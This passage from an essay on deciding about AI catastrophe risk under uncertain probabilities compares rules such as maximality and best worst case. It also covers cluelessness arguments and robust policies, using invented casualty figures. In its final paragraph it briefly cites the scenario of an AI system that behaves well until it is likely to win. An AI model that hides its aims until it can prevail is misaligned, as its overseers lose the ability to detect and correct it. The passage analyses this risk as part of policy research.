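A more cautious government could look at the worst expected result for each option and choose the least bad. The worst case for all three is a 10% risk, which means 800 million expected deaths if it carries on, 720 million with the programme and 430 million with the halt, including deaths caused by the halt itself. It would therefore choose the halt, and would do so even if the halt itself caused 300 million deaths, because this rule in effect treats the risk as 10% and ignores the rest of the range. If the range went up to 80%, to include forecasters as worried as Soares, a government following the rule would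 choose a halt that caused 2.5 billion deaths. The rule is therefore a bad one for a subject where one extreme forecaster can set the top of the range.

The remaining approach is to look for an option that is acceptable whatever the probability is, even if it is never the best. If "acceptable" means never much worse than carrying on, the programme passes and the halt fails, because the halt could lead to the loss of 30 million lives for almost no benefit. But if "acceptable" means leaving a risk of at most 5%, only the halt passes, because the programme would leave a risk of 9%.

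| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected lives at 5% | Halt |
| Maximise expected lives at 0.3% | Programme |
| Maximality | Programme or halt |
| Best worst case | Halt |
| Never much worse than carrying on | Programme |
| Never leave a risk above 5% | Halt |

None of the rules recommends carrying on, as long as the programme works as described. They differ on the halt because of choices about values and about the edges of the range, which more forecasting would not settle.

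Some people dislike unknown odds. If they could win a prize by drawing a red ball, they would rather draw from an urn they know is half red than from one with an unknown mixture. A donor like this might favour malaria nets, whose effects researchers have measured, over AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational, but they also argue that altruists who hold it should care about how uncertain the world's prospects are, and that reducing a risk need not make those prospects more uncertain.

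In the example, the programme's benefit is highly uncertain, anywhere from 30,000 to 80 million lives saved. But the programme narrows the range of expected deaths, lowering the top from 800 million to 720 million while barely changing the bottom, which is 0.8 million without it. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about how many people will die should therefore want the programme.

### When even the direction is unclear

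Uncertainty about whether safety work helps or harms is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the size of the danger. The calculations so far all assume that it makes catastrophe less likely, but it could do the opposite. A technique that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful, so companies might deploy them sooner and in riskier places. If the government thinks the programme could raise the risk by a fiftieth, then at a 10% probability of catastrophe it might cause 16 million deaths, and maximality no longer rules out doing nothing.

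Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. Mogensen illustrates it with a priest's story that a boy named Johann Kühberger rescued the young Adolf Hitler from the Danube. Almost any action will have consequences for as long as there are people, and for someone who values everyone equally, the unforeseeable consequences probably outweigh the ones anybody can foresee.

Mogensen argues that this undermines even the easiest comparisons between charities. Malaria nets save children's lives much more cheaply than the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes. But saving lives may raise or lower the future population, and nobody knows which, or whether a larger population would be better. If a rational person's credences are imprecise enough to reflect this uncertainty, some admissible probabilities will favour one charity and some the other, and under maximality a donor may give to either.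 Mogensen concludes that nobody has a convincing decision theory that gives the far future serious weight, accounts for how little people know about it, and still supports the usual effective altruist priorities. He does not recommend indifference between the charities.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI safety differs from an ordinary good deed because it is intended to affect the long run. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also doubt that any reasonable set of credences includes numbers low enough to defeat their case. As an example of an unreasonable view, they describe someone who expects 100 trillion future people, puts the risk from AI at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. On these figures, $100 spent on AI safety would save a thousandth of a life, less than the same money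 spent on bed nets.

They admit that this is contentious, but they understate how contentious it is. Thorstad put the risk from power-seeking AI at 0.00002%, a fiftieth of the figure they call part of an unreasonable view. He may well be wrong, but he had read Carlsmith's full report and answered it premise by premise. It is hard to exclude his estimate from the reasonable range without first refuting his arguments about AI.

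A newer objection is that people have not thought of many of the outcomes that matter. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages trying to improve the far future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because speeding up science would not have occurred to them. Greaves and MacAskill think a careful person can handle this by giving some probability to "everything I haven't thought of".

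*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that this cannot work. Its first premise is that, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone's good, a person needs some reason to expect that a fully informed and rational version of themselves would judge the preferred action's total consequences to be better. The second is that people have no such reason if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and the third is that everyone's understanding of their effects on the whole future is that coarse. The paper concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives nobody grounds for preferring any action to any other.

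DiGiovanni rejects the natural assumption that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out, so that we can decide based on the known effects. He argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. He adds that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of an action, and presumably have more to discover.

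*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, one of the replies, argues that he has gone much too far. It accepts that such questions are difficult but argues that there is no reason to conclude that nobody could ever form a reasonable expectation about them, however carefully they investigate. This is a persuasive reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't show that today's expectations are good enough to act on, which is what a donor needs to know.

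The EA Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. Several entries attacked maximality, two of them in their titles (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026).

Thornley won first prize with an argument that people can rule out some options even if they accept imprecise credences. The government's choice can illustrate this if we add a partial halt that removes a quarter of the risk and loses 20 million lives. The partial halt is never the best option, but maximality permits it because it is better than the full halt at low risks and better than the programme at high ones. If the government instead tosses a coin to choose between the programme and the full halt, then at a 0.01% risk the coin toss loses 14.8 million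 lives in expectation, while the partial halt loses 19.8 million. At 10%, the coin toss saves 225 million and the partial halt saves 180 million. The coin toss is also better at every risk in between, so the government has no reason to pick the partial halt.

This result rules out only options that aren't best on any admissible probability. One of the judges replied that being best on some probability is very weak support for an option, since the same option may look terrible on another. The full halt, for example, is best on one admissible probability and looks terrible on another.

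DiGiovanni's conclusion is also limited to total consequences, and he says that people who are clueless about those can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. A government with a duty to protect its own citizens over the next few decades needs to predict far fewer consequences than a philanthropist trying to improve the whole future. It still has to consider whether a safety programme might backfire, but it can look for evidence, such as whether companies release systems sooner after adopting a new safety technique. Cluelessness is therefore a much bigger problem for the longtermist case for AI safety than for Shulman and Thornley's.

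### Policies that hold up at both ends

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They say such policies exist, though their essay leaves the details for later. Better protection for power grids and hospitals against cyberattack would be one candidate, since criminals already attack them. Some of the pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would also qualify, because they would be worth having even if no AI system ever helped anyone make a weapon.

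Narayanan and Kapoor's test is a good way to choose what to do first, because people who disagree about AI can agree on it. But a reader of the essay asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. The government's safety programme passes the test, since it does some good even if the risk is 0.01%. If the risk is 10%, the programme leaves nine tenths of the danger in place, and a government that did nothing else would have prepared only for the sceptics being right.

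Governments could do better by preparing for a halt without starting one. They could agree in advance on what evidence would justify stopping, and build the means to check that everyone had stopped. Suppose the money this takes could otherwise have saved 100,000 lives. Suppose also that if the risk is really 10%, there is a 50% chance that clear warning signs appear in time and governments halt, and that if the risk is 0.01%, there is a 1% chance that a false alarm causes a halt. In expectation, the preparations would save about 185 million lives in the first case and lose about 400,000 in the second. An immediate halt would lose nearly 30 million in the second case.

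These numbers are invented too, and the most important is the one-half chance of a warning. It will seem too low to someone who expects dangerous systems to misbehave visibly while they are still weak, and too high to someone who agrees with Carlsmith that a system might behave well until it was likely to win. If the chance were one in ten, the preparations would save 37 million lives at a 10% risk, less than half as many as the programme, and people who waited for a warning would usually wait too long.
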